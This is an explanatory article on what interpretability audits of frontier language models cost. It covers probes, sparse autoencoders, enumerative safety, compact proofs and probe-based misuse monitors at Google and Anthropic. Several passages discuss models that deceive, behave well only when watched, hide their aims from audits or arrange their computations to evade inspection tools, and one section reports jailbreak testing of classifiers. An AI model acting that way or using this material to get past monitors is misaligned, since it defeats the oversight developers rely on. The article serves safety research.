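# What it costs to audit a frontier AI model by looking inside it

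## What an interpretability audit is and what its cost is measured against

An interpretability audit examines an AI model's internal activity to support or refute a stated claim about the model's safety. The models are large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, and a frontier model is one of the most capable of its time. A developer trains such a model on trillions of words of text, which produces billions of numbers called weights or parameters. Nobody wrote these numbers by hand or can read them the way a programmer reads code. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what they do. An audit applies its methods to one model and one question, such as whether the model behaves differently when a prompt looks like a test.

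The cost of an audit varies widely with how much of the model the auditors want to understand.

### Inside a language model

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a long list of numbers and sends the lists through a stack of layers, each with two parts. An attention block moves information between tokens, so the list for "she" can take in information from a name three sentences earlier. An MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron) then works on each token separately. It multiplies the list by a grid of weights, puts each result through a simple non-linear function, and multiplies by a second grid to return to the original length. The intermediate results are the block's neurons. Both blocks add their output to the token's list, and after the last layer the model converts the list into a prediction of the next token.

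The length of the list is the model's width. A model's activations are the numbers it computes at each layer for each token. Auditors mostly study the activations, which change with every text, rather than the weights, which stay fixed once training ends. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 61 layers and a width of 7,168 (DeepSeek-AI, *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024), so keeping one list per layer means keeping 437,248 numbers for every token.

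A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, such as legal citations and Korean text, so its activity has no one meaning. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations, spread over many neurons. A space of 7,168 dimensions has room for only 7,168 exactly perpendicular directions but vastly more nearly perpendicular ones, since two directions picked at random typically overlap by only about 0.01, on a scale where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. Any one token involves only a few of the model's concepts, so these small overlaps rarely add up to much confusion. Researchers therefore began to study features instead of neurons. A feature is a direction in activation space that tends to stand for one recognisable concept. This is a simplification,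 and *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, also reviews work that models concepts as whole subspaces or curved surfaces, because single directions may not capture them.

The move from neurons to features makes audits expensive. Neurons are part of the architecture, so anyone who has the weights can list them, but features have to be found. Researchers usually do this by training a second network on the model's activations. That network learns a dictionary of directions from which it can rebuild each activation using only a few entries at a time. The entries are unlabeled, so a person or another model then has to work out what each one represents.

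### How an audit differs from testing a model's answers

Most safety testing looks at behaviour. Testers send prompts, read the answers and count how often something goes wrong. This needs no more access than an ordinary customer has, and it measures what people ultimately care about. But a model can answer well in tests and still answer badly elsewhere, particularly if it detects signs that it is being tested.

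In an interpretability audit, investigators may use the same prompts as in behavioural testing, but they also record the model's activations. They can check whether a feature associated with tests is active while the model gives a reassuring answer. They can also suppress that feature and see whether the answer changes, which is not possible in behavioural testing.

Looking inside still leaves a sampling problem. The auditors see activations only on the texts they run, so they miss any feature that none of those texts activates. Features can also be hard to interpret. In an example from Lamsiyah and colleagues, a feature may predict the sentiment of a text, let researchers change the sentiment of the output, or be part of how the model itself judges sentiment. Each claim needs its own test because evidence for one does not establish the others. The cost of an audit that makes the strongest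 kind of claim must therefore include the corresponding checks.

### The kinds of cost

Compute is the easiest cost to count. It is measured in FLOP, and one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on real numbers. Auditors use compute to run the model and collect its activations, to train their tools, and to run those tools.

Storage can become a problem early. At two bytes per number, storing one list of activations per layer of DeepSeek-V3 takes almost 0.9 megabytes per token, so a billion tokens would fill about 875 terabytes. Auditors can avoid most of this by computing activations when they need them and then discarding them, but they have to recompute them each time they need them again.

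Auditors pay language-model fees when they use another model to label features, and are charged for its input and output tokens. These fees grow with the number of features. Investigators also spend working time forming hypotheses about the audited model and trying to refute them. This time is harder to predict, because nobody knows beforehand how many leads will be unproductive.

An audit's elapsed time matters separately from its working time, because the developer may have to wait for the audit to finish before releasing the model. DeepSeek pretrained its model in less than two months, so a two-month audit between training and release would delay the model for longer than pretraining took.

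An audit also requires access to the model's internals. Anyone can download the weights of DeepSeek-V3, but the weights of most frontier models stay with their developers, and a customer who gets only text back cannot see the activations. An outside auditor needs the developer's permission, and probably a secure environment and help from some of the developer's engineers. This access is hard to price, but an outsider cannot begin without it.

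### Counting the compute of training

A figure for an audit means little without something to hold it against. The natural yardstick is pretraining compute, the FLOP that a developer spends on the model's main training run. A simple rule gives a good estimate:

pretraining compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The approximation that training takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token goes back at least to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). For each token, the model multiplies each weight by an input and adds the product to a running sum, which takes 2 FLOP per weight. Training then compares the prediction with the actual next token and works backwards through the layers. This backward pass takes two more matrix multiplications, each as large as the forward one, as *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* explains. One computes how each weight should change, and the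 other carries the error back to the previous layer. Together they add 4 FLOP per weight, for a total of 6.

Auditors collect activations by running text through the finished model. This takes only the forward pass, so each token needs a third of the compute it needs in training, and an audit uses far fewer tokens. Passing a billion tokens through DeepSeek-V3 takes about 7.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or roughly 0.002 per cent of its pretraining compute. If an audit is expensive, the expense comes from what the auditors do with the activations afterwards.

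The word "active" in the rule matters for mixture-of-experts models like DeepSeek-V3. In all but the first three layers, DeepSeek replaced the single large MLP block with 257 small ones, called experts. Each token goes through one expert that handles every token and 8 that the model selects from the other 256, so only 37 billion of the 671 billion parameters are used for a given token. Epoch AI is a non-profit institute that tracks the resources behind AI, and its method page, *Estimation*, counts only the active experts. Counting all 671 billion parameters would inflate the result eighteenfold.

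The rule also leaves out the computation used to compare tokens inside the attention blocks, which grows with the length of the text. *CWM* (2025), a report on an open-weights model for code, gives a formula for this. The formula adds roughly 14 per cent to the rule's estimate when adapted to DeepSeek-V3's unusually wide attention heads and the sequences of about 4,000 tokens that DeepSeek used in pretraining. That is tolerable for a rough measure, given that the European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models, accepts estimates of training compute with an error margin of 30 per cent.

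The same guidelines also help determine what counts toward the figure an audit's cost is measured against. Providers need not include compute for purely diagnostic work, such as model evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour). An interpretability audit presumably counts as diagnostic too. If the developer retrained the model because of what the auditors found, the compute for retraining would be included.

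### DeepSeek-V3 as the reference model

DeepSeek-V3 is a convenient reference model because its developer published all the figures needed for the calculation. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* also gives the cost of training. Pretraining took 2.664 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800s, or $5.328 million at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour. Extending the model to longer texts and final tuning brought the total to 2.788 million GPU-hours and $5.576 million. These figures cover only the official training run and exclude earlier research, trial experiments and staff salaries.

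Dividing the pretraining cost by the compute gives a price of about $1.60 per 10¹⁸ FLOP. At that price, 1% of the reference model's pretraining compute is worth about $53,000, which is less than a year's pay for one experienced researcher in most places where AI companies operate. The price probably understates what auditors would pay for the same amount of compute, because DeepSeek's engineers had carefully tuned their training code and research code tends to use hardware less efficiently.

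DeepSeek-V3 is no longer at the frontier and is used here only for arithmetic. Epoch AI's table of models above 10²⁵ FLOP and its separate figure for xAI's Grok 4 show how much less compute DeepSeek-V3 took to train than the largest models.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of DeepSeek-V3 | Quality of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1 | From published parameters and tokens |
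| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 6 | Low precision |
| Llama 3.1-405B (Meta) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 12 | High precision |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 46 | Speculative |
| Grok-3 (xAI) | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 140 | High precision |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 150 | From xAI's statements, often vague |

Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run. The page is undated but links to polling data from July 2026. Epoch estimates that the run cost $490 million and used 246 million Nvidia H100 GPU-hours. That is about $1 per 10¹⁸ FLOP, close to DeepSeek's rate, so converting between compute and money seems accurate to within a factor of about two.

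The estimates are less reliable. Where a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores, and when it tested this method on models with known compute, the answers were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It lists no compute figure for the closed models of 2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for September 2026 compares GPT-6 Astra with Claude Fable 5.1, but by benchmark score. Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that pace the largest runs of 2026 would be well past 10²⁷ FLOP. This figure is an extrapolation from the trend, not a measurement of any particular model.

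### A small overhead or a second training run

An interpretability audit could, in principle, take anywhere from a tiny fraction of a model's pretraining compute to far more than all of it. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations to detect one chosen concept, adds about one part in five million to the compute for each token when it reads a single layer of the reference model. Anthropic said in 2024 that finding all of a model's features with the methods it had then would take far more compute than training the model had.

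The probe can only find what somebody thought to look for, while the inventory might turn up a problem that nobody had named. If a serious audit requires most of the inventory, developers would do it only when compelled to, but if something much cheaper is enough, they could afford to audit every release.

The most expensive audits look less alarming when compared with a developer's total spending on research and development compute than with pretraining compute, the standard comparison. Developers spend a great deal on experiments that never become a product, and Epoch AI found that final training runs made up a minority of this spending at three companies, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute was about $9 billion in 2025. An audit as expensive as the whole Grok 4 run would have cost a little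 over 5 per cent of that. The comparison is rough because Grok 4 is another company's model, but it suggests that the richest developers might be able to afford even an audit that rivalled the cost of training, though an academic group or a public institute could not.

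## Deciding what the audit must show and how much of the model it must cover

How much of a model the auditors need to understand depends on the claim the audit has to support. They can give a developer an alarm that goes off when the model processes text about nerve agents while understanding very little of the model, but to assure a regulator that the model has no hidden goal of any kind, they need to understand nearly all of it. Most audits aim to support one of four kinds of claim, listed here from weakest to strongest.

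| Kind of claim | Example | What the auditors must understand |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring: a named concept can be monitored | "We can tell when the model is processing text about nerve agents." | One direction in the activations, often at a single layer |
| Detection: the audit would find a problem of a known kind | "If training had taught the model to flatter users, we would probably have noticed." | Enough of the model for the problem to leave a visible trace |
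| Absence: no problem of a given class exists anywhere in the model | "Nothing in the model makes it deceive its users." | Every feature, and how the features work together |
| Proof: behaviour stays within a proven bound | "The model answers at least 95% of these questions correctly." | Every part, or a worst-case limit on the parts that nobody understands |

For a monitoring claim, the auditors need labelled examples of the concept and a linear probe trained on them. Neel Nanda leads a Google DeepMind team that works on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the algorithms inside a model. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple and boring but effective. A monitoring claim is narrow, however, because a probe for nerve agents gives much the same reading whether the model is about to help a poisoner or refuse.

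A detection claim includes a detection rate, which is the share of models with a given kind of problem in which the audit would find it. Auditors can estimate this rate with auditing games, in which they plant problems in models and count how often investigators find them. The audit can leave much of the model unexplained, as long as the problem shows up somewhere the investigators look.

An absence claim is much harder to support, because a single counterexample anywhere in the model makes it false.

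### Checking every feature

The obvious way to support an absence claim is to list all of a model's features and check each one, which researchers call enumerative safety. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, traces the idea to *Interpretability Dreams* and Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022).

The argument is that testers can never try every prompt, but a model's features, though numerous, are finite. With a complete list of features, auditors could make statements about all of them at once. These statements would cover problems nobody had imagined, because even an unfamiliar problem would have to consist of features on the list.

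A capable model will have features that represent deception whether or not it deceives anyone, because it needs them for tasks such as summarising a spy novel. An audit therefore could not rely on looking for such features and finding none. The auditors would have to show that these features play no part in the circuits that determine what the model tells its own users, which requires a map of how the features interact as well as a list of them.

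The strategy also assumes that features account for everything the model does. The Alignment Forum essay argues that strong versions of this assumption are probably false, though weaker ones probably hold. If some of the model's computation doesn't consist of features, auditors could check every feature and still miss a danger.

Even if the assumption holds, nobody has come close to a complete list. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and believed that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. On those figures, the list would be roughly 3% complete.

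The standard objection to enumerative safety is that the dangerous mechanism could be among the 97% of the model's concepts that the dictionary misses. How much this matters depends on whether the gaps are random. Suppose a dangerous mechanism uses ten features, and the dictionary holds a random 3% of the model's concepts. The dictionary then has a 26% chance of including at least one of the ten. If it holds 20% of the concepts, the chance rises to 89%, and at 90% it is practically certain. With random gaps, even an incomplete dictionary would often give investigators a first lead, if they recognised it.

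But the gaps seem to follow a pattern. Researchers usually learn a dictionary by training a sparse autoencoder, and *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that larger autoencoders mostly do poorly on the same contexts as smaller ones. A mechanism in one of these gaps might therefore stay hidden even if the auditors paid for a larger dictionary.

Nanda raised the same difficulty in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He asked whether auditors would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model to rule out a deception circuit. A commenter on the post suggested that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could get around the question by running only that part and discarding the rest, along with anything dangerous in it.

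That would turn the unexplained remainder from a safety problem into a small loss of performance, but it would need far better explanations than anyone had. Another participant replied that existing explanations captured at best 20 to 50% of the tiny parts of models they dealt with. Even a rebuilt activation might not be fully understood, because it consists of features with exact numerical strengths, and those numbers could carry information missing from the features' labels. The supposedly clean model would then still contain some of the unexplained computation.

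### Starting from suspicious behaviour

Auditors who settle for a detection claim can avoid most of this work, because they can start from something odd the model did and examine only the parts of the model that may be involved. Suppose a coding model keeps leaving security holes in critical software. The auditors record its activations on those tasks, look for features that are active there but not on ordinary code, and suppress them to see whether the holes disappear.

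Nanda considers this one of the more promising uses of interpretability. The internal evidence doesn't have to be conclusive, because investigators can use it to form a hypothesis and then test that hypothesis by other means. Starting from bad behaviour also helps investigators persuade others. One commenter on his post doubted that anyone could convince other people that a model was deceptive without behavioural evidence, and these investigations already have some.

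Another commenter argued that auditors don't need anything close to enumerative safety. On this view, a fairly capable and nearly aligned model will end up either pretending to be aligned while protecting its real goals, or helping its developers make its successors safer. Auditors would only have to find out which, by checking whether the level of deception is high and rising or low and falling. The argument depends on these being the only two stable outcomes, and the commenter acknowledged that the problem could become truly hard if other assumptions failed.

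The main limit of working backwards is that investigators need an odd behaviour to start from, and a model that behaves well whenever anyone is watching won't show them one. They can still search for signs of particular problems, such as features that represent tests or concealment, but they have to guess which problems to search for.

### Proving a bound

Investigators usually hope that the parts of a model they leave unexplained do nothing important, but in a proof they have to assume that those parts behave in the most damaging way possible. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using models small enough for the proofs to be feasible.

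Their models are trained to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each model has a single attention head, no MLP block, a width of 32 and about 8,300 parameters. The team trained 151 of them from different random starting points, and on average they got 99.92% of inputs right.

The researchers first worked out how one of the models finds the largest number. Its attention head gives more weight to larger numbers, and each increase of one multiplies the attention by about 3.4. The head then copies the number it attends to most into the output. Measurements on all 151 models fitted this explanation.

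Gross and colleagues then wrote 102 proof strategies. Each consists of a program and a mathematical argument. The program takes a model's weights and calculates an accuracy that the model is guaranteed to reach, and the argument shows that this calculation is valid for any such model. They measured the length of a proof mainly by the compute needed to run the program.

| Proof strategy | Compute (FLOP) | Guaranteed accuracy |
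|---|---|---|
| Brute force: run every possible input | 2⁴⁷ (about 1.4 × 10¹⁴) | 99.92% |
| Cubic: check only simplified inputs | 2²⁵ (about 3.4 × 10⁷) | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic: also use how attention depends on size | 2²¹ (about 2.1 × 10⁶) | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without one refinement | 2²¹ (about 2.1 × 10⁶) | 34.9% |

The brute-force proof runs the model on all 64⁴ possible inputs, nearly 17 million of them, and counts the right answers, so it requires no understanding of how the model works.

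The cubic proof uses the fact that the model's computation splits into a few separate paths. It shows that if the model is right on certain simple sequences, with at most three different numbers in them, it must also be right on the more varied sequences made from the same numbers. The number of cases to check therefore grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, and 64³ is only about 262,000.

The sub-cubic proofs rely on the discovery that attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number attended to. A proof can therefore group all the numbers well below the maximum and check only the worst case for the group. This saves work, but the worst case may combine conditions that never occur together in a real input, so the guarantee is weaker.

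The first shortcut cuts the compute by a factor of about four million and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. The next one cuts the compute by only another factor of 16 and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by 25 points.

A better understanding of the model can recover some of that loss. The last two rows of the table differ by a refinement in how worst cases are added up. When two quantities depend on the same number, a careless proof assumes the worst value of that number for each quantity separately, even though the number can't have two values at once. The refinement moves most of the shared dependence into one of the quantities, which doubled the guarantee for roughly the same compute. The guarantees also tended to be tighter for models whose attention fitted the simple explanation more closely.

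This makes the method useful for certifying models and also for checking explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends it for the latter because auditors can turn an explanation from any source into a proof and see how good a bound they get. The paper names two follow-ups, by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025).

None of this is close to feasible for a frontier model. The reference model, DeepSeek-V3, has about 80 million times as many parameters as these toy models. Testing every possible input by brute force is infeasible even when the inputs are very short. A typical vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10²⁰ possible four-token inputs, and running DeepSeek-V3 on all of them would take about nine million times its pretraining compute.

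The shorter proofs have a different problem. Attention in the toy models comes from multiplying several grids of weights together. When the researchers simplified each grid separately, the individual errors were small. But to prove a limit on the total error, the researchers had to assume that the errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting limit was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. This happened within a single layer, and DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors cancel out. They suggest that future work could aim for guarantees about typical cases, which would be weaker than a proof but perhaps feasible.

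An auditor would also need a formal definition of the property to be proved. "Output the largest number" is easy to define, but nobody has a comparable definition of deceiving a user. A guarantee about average performance would also be a poor fit for rare disasters. The cubic proof guarantees only that the model fails on at most 4.7% of inputs, when the real failure rate is about 0.08%, and that bound would leave a lot of room for failure in a model that controls something dangerous.

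### What a clean result is worth

If absence claims and proofs are out of reach for large models, auditors are left with detection claims, and the question becomes how high the detection rate has to be. The answer depends on two other numbers: how likely the model was to be misaligned before the audit, and how often the audit raises a false alarm about a good model. "Misaligned" here means that the model pursues aims its developers did not intend. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a model is misaligned after a clean result is:

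p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Here p is the chance before the audit, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate.

Suppose p and f are both 5% and there are 10,000 models, of which 500 are misaligned and 9,500 are aligned. The audit raises a false alarm on 475 of the aligned models and clears the other 9,025. If it detects half of the misaligned models, it also clears the other 250, so 2.7% of the 9,275 cleared models are misaligned. If it detects 90%, it clears only 50 misaligned models, and the remaining risk is about 0.55%.

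| Detection rate | Chance of misalignment after a clean result | Chance of misalignment after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.7% | 34% |
| 90% | 0.55% | 49% |
| 99% | 0.055% | 51% |

An audit that finds half of all bad models only reduces the risk that a model that passes is bad from 5% to 2.7%, which is little reassurance for an expensive procedure. Each further tenfold cut in the number of missed models cuts the remaining risk about tenfold. Alarms are less informative, because good models are so much more common than bad ones that about half of alarms are false even with a 99% detection rate. A developer therefore has to budget for following up alarms and can't treat the first one as proof that the model is bad.

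The starting estimate of the chance of misalignment matters as much as the audit. If that estimate were 20%, a model that passed an audit with a 90% detection rate would still have a 2.6% chance of being misaligned, about the same as a model that started at 5% and passed the much weaker audit. Nobody knows the right starting estimate for a frontier model, so all of these percentages are illustrative.

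High detection rates are also expensive to demonstrate, because somebody has to build and investigate every test model. To show with 95% confidence that an audit finds at least 90% of planted problems, the auditors could test it on 29 models and find the problem in every one. For a rate of 99%, they would need 299 models, again with no misses. The result would apply only to problems like the planted ones, and a model that had learned to hide its aims from this kind of audit could be much harder to catch.

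### Can interpretability become reliable enough?

Amodei thinks it can. He starts from the fact that developers don't design a model's inner workings, which emerge from training in a way he compares to growing a plant. Developers therefore can't predict what a model will do in every situation or rule out the behaviours they worry about. Deception makes this worse, because a deceptive model would try to look fine in tests. Amodei compares relying on its outward behaviour to trying to find out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them.

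He wants a "brain scan" with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie, a drive for power and weaknesses that let users get around the model's safeguards. He bet strongly that interpretability would make this possible within five to ten years, and Anthropic set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He was optimistic because of recent progress in tracing circuits and an exercise in which several teams, some using interpretability tools, found a problem that colleagues had planted in a model. But he worried that AI might advance faster than interpretability. He expected that systems as capable as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.

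This aim is ambitious, but it is still about detecting problems, and a scan that finds "most model problems" could still miss some. Amodei compares the process to doctors scanning a patient, prescribing a treatment and then scanning again to see whether it worked. Developers who did the same would pay for several audits of each model. At the time, he opposed making such scans compulsory because it wasn't clear what a law should require.

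Nanda no longer believes that interpretability is a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. He agrees that behaviour can mislead, but he thinks people who argue as Amodei does hold interpretability to a lower standard than behavioural tests. Interpretability tools miss some features and misdescribe others, and researchers have no answer key for checking how much they have understood. Models also seem to contain a long tail of messy rules and special cases alongside their cleaner mechanisms. Nanda guesses that deception would be among the cleaner mechanisms, but he isn't sure. A capable model might also learn to arrange its computations so that the tools can't read them.

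His pessimism is limited to very high reliability, which he loosely puts at a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and to systems much more intelligent than people. He also allows that large numbers of AI researchers might make breakthroughs he can't foresee. He still expects interpretability to be useful for systems that aren't yet much more intelligent than people, and he thinks it has a better chance of showing that a model is misaligned than of showing that it isn't.

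Nanda has since moved further from the idea of understanding everything. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, reports that he considers the most ambitious vision of the field "probably dead". In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda explained that his team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole models and now chose work it could test against concrete safety goals. One of his examples was Anthropic's study of whether Claude Sonnet recognised that it was being evaluated, in which adding a direction to the activations worked better than more complex methods.

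Amodei and Nanda disagree mainly about how good the tools will become, and less about what to do with imperfect ones. If Amodei is right, a single scan might eventually give most of the assurance a developer wants. Developers should combine several flawed methods if Nanda is right, running cheap probes all the time, more expensive tests when a probe fires, and behavioural checks alongside them.

Such a combination helps more when the methods fail on different models. The audit that detects half of misaligned models leaves a risk of 2.7%. With a second test that has the same detection and false-alarm rates, two clean results lower the risk to 1.4% if the tests' errors are independent, but leave it at 2.7% if both tests are wrong about exactly the same models.

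## Using linear probes for concepts named in advance

If developers combine several imperfect methods, the linear probe is the obvious one to run all the time. Google and Anthropic use probes to watch for misuse of their commercial models. People who build probes spend far more on labelled examples and testing than on compute.

### Building a probe

Suppose auditors want to know when DeepSeek-V3 is processing a request to break into a computer system. They start by collecting texts and labelling each one as an attack or as harmless. The harmless texts should include some about computer security, such as a student's question about a famous hack. Otherwise, the probe could score well just by recognising the topic.

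The auditors then run the texts through the model and choose a layer to read. They can train a quick probe at each of several layers and choose the layer whose probe does best on examples left out of training. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* to choose layer 31 of 80 in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B.

The probe multiplies each of the 7,168 numbers in a token's activation by a weight and adds up the results, along with a constant b:

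score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₇₁₆₈x₇₁₆₈ + b

The function 1 / (1 + e^(−score)) converts the score into a number between 0 and 1, which auditors can read as a rough probability. Training adjusts the weights and the constant until this number is close to 1 for most attacks and close to 0 for most harmless texts.

A probe scores each token in a text, then combines the scores into a single result for the whole text. It can take the average or the highest score. A variant called an attention probe learns a second set of weights that determines how much each token counts.

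Next, the auditors set a threshold above which the probe raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more attacks but causes more false alarms, so the choice depends on which mistake is worse. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes built at Google DeepMind to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. The team weighted the false alarm rate on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks.

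Finally, the auditors test the probe on texts that differ from the ones they used to build it. Kramár and colleagues set their threshold using ordinary non-coding prompts, then measured false alarms on coding prompts.

### Compute, labels and testing

A linear probe uses 2 × 7,168 = 14,336 FLOP per token to read one layer of DeepSeek-V3, compared with 7.4 × 10¹⁰ for the model's forward pass. A probe that reads all 61 layers uses about 874,000 FLOP per token, so auditors could run more than 800 of them with 1% of the compute the forward pass uses.

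Training a probe is cheap too. Running ten thousand texts of 1,000 tokens each through DeepSeek-V3 takes 7.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which costs about $1.20 at $1.60 per 10¹⁸ FLOP. Fitting the probe's weights takes less than a thousandth as much compute, even with a thousand passes over the data. If inefficient code wasted 99% of the compute, the total would still be only about $120.

Labels can cost far more. If a security specialist charges $100 an hour and spends three minutes on each text, labelling all 10,000 costs $50,000, almost 1% of the cost of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining compute. A language model can label them much more cheaply, but the probe then learns the concept as that model labels it. McKenzie and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label both their training and test data. They checked samples by hand and found substantial agreement with its labels, but acknowledge that their probes may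 have learned GPT-4o's interpretation of the concept rather than a broader one.

The team needed at most two hours on one Nvidia A100 GPU to train a probe, and storing all the data and activations cost less than $10 a month. The whole project used about $7,000 of compute, including failed experiments and the language models trained for comparison.

Testing needs more data than training. Kramár and colleagues trained their final probes on 3,175 prompts but collected more than 20 times as many for setting thresholds and testing. Most of these were ordinary traffic or automatically generated variations on known attacks, so specialists did not have to label each one. The team had to drop 1,711 of its 2,147 long attack prompts from the tests because the requests inside them matched ones in the training data.

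### Probes in place of a second language model

The usual alternative to a probe is a monitor, a second language model that reads each conversation and classifies it. McKenzie and colleagues compared the two on high-stakes interactions, such as requests for medical advice, in which a model's answer could lead to serious harm. They trained their probes on about 8,000 synthetic texts and tested them on six other datasets, including medical notes and deliberately provocative prompts.

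The paper measures performance by AUROC, the chance that a classifier gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. Its attention probe averaged about 0.92, where guessing would give 0.5. This roughly matched monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters. An 8-billion-parameter monitor takes about 16 billion FLOP per token and the probe takes about 16,000, so the paper claims that the probe uses six orders of magnitude less compute.

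That saving applies only when the activations are free, as they are when the model is already answering a user. An auditor who runs DeepSeek-V3 only to apply a probe has to pay for the forward pass, which costs more than four times as much per token as running the 8-billion-parameter monitor. The cost is easier to justify if the auditor applies many probes in the same run.

The probe did worse when false alarms had to be rare. At a threshold that flagged 1% of low-stakes conversations, it caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, compared with 55% for the best monitor. If only one conversation in 10,000 were high-stakes, a probe with these rates would catch 43 of the 100 high-stakes conversations in a million and raise almost 10,000 false alarms. It could therefore work as a first filter, but a person or another system would have to check what it flags.

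Google DeepMind's main difficulty was very long prompts, which can include entire codebases. The harmless long prompts in its tests averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The table shows how some of its classifiers performed. The last column combines all the test sets, weighting false alarms on ordinary prompts most heavily.

| Classifier | False alarms on ordinary prompts | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Weighted error |
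|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaging over tokens | 1.1% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 6.2% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 3.5% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| Rolling-window attention probe | 0.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a monitor | 0.3% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 2.0% |

The linear probe averages its scores over the whole prompt, so a short attack hidden in a codebase barely changes the result. The rolling-window probe computes a weighted average for every run of ten tokens and keeps the highest. It handled long attacks well despite being trained only on shorter prompts. An attention probe trained on long prompts performed slightly better overall, but its training cost 22 times as much because the activations did not fit in the accelerators' memory.

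Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro slightly outperformed all the probes in the paper's results, although one sentence in the paper claims that a probe outperformed every language model. The margins of error are wide, and a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. In the best arrangement, a probe decided the clear cases and passed fewer than 10% of prompts to Flash, which gave a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Google has since put probes informed by this work into its commercial Gemini service.

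Anthropic uses a similar arrangement to protect Claude Sonnet 4.5 against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which screens for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads the model's activations as the model writes an answer. If the probe's score is too high, a classifier built from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores.

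In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. The system used about a fortieth of the compute of an earlier design that ran a language model on every exchange. Adding the probe cut compute roughly eightfold, and earlier improvements accounted for the rest of the saving. The new system used 3.5% as much compute as the company's previous generation of classifiers. Anthropic reported that the original version added 23% to the cost of running the model, so the new one might add less than 1%, if the two measurements are comparable.

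Labels cost little in this case because Anthropic already had a pipeline for producing synthetic training data, and a larger classifier could score the examples. Using more than about a quarter of the data did not improve the probe. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to jailbreak the complete system. At $100 an hour, that would cost about $174,000, or more than 3% of the cost of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining compute. They found one serious vulnerability, but no single jailbreak got detailed answers to all eight target questions.

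The Anthropic team also found that scores from the probe and the Haiku classifier agreed less than scores from two separate language-model classifiers did. Averaging the probe's scores with the Haiku classifier's worked better than using either alone, so a probe can make a monitoring system more accurate as well as cheaper.

### How probes fail

A probe can learn a cue that often accompanies a concept instead of the concept. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probe for high-stakes prompts flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors, but classified it as low-stakes when they removed the word "emergency". The probe could also miss unethical requests phrased in ethical language, such as a prompt advocating "responsible money laundering".

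Testers can find such errors by changing a few words while keeping the stakes the same. They can also train a classifier on word counts alone. If it does as well as the probe, the probe may have learned little more than vocabulary. The probe in this study did much better than such a classifier, so wording cues explain only some of its behaviour.

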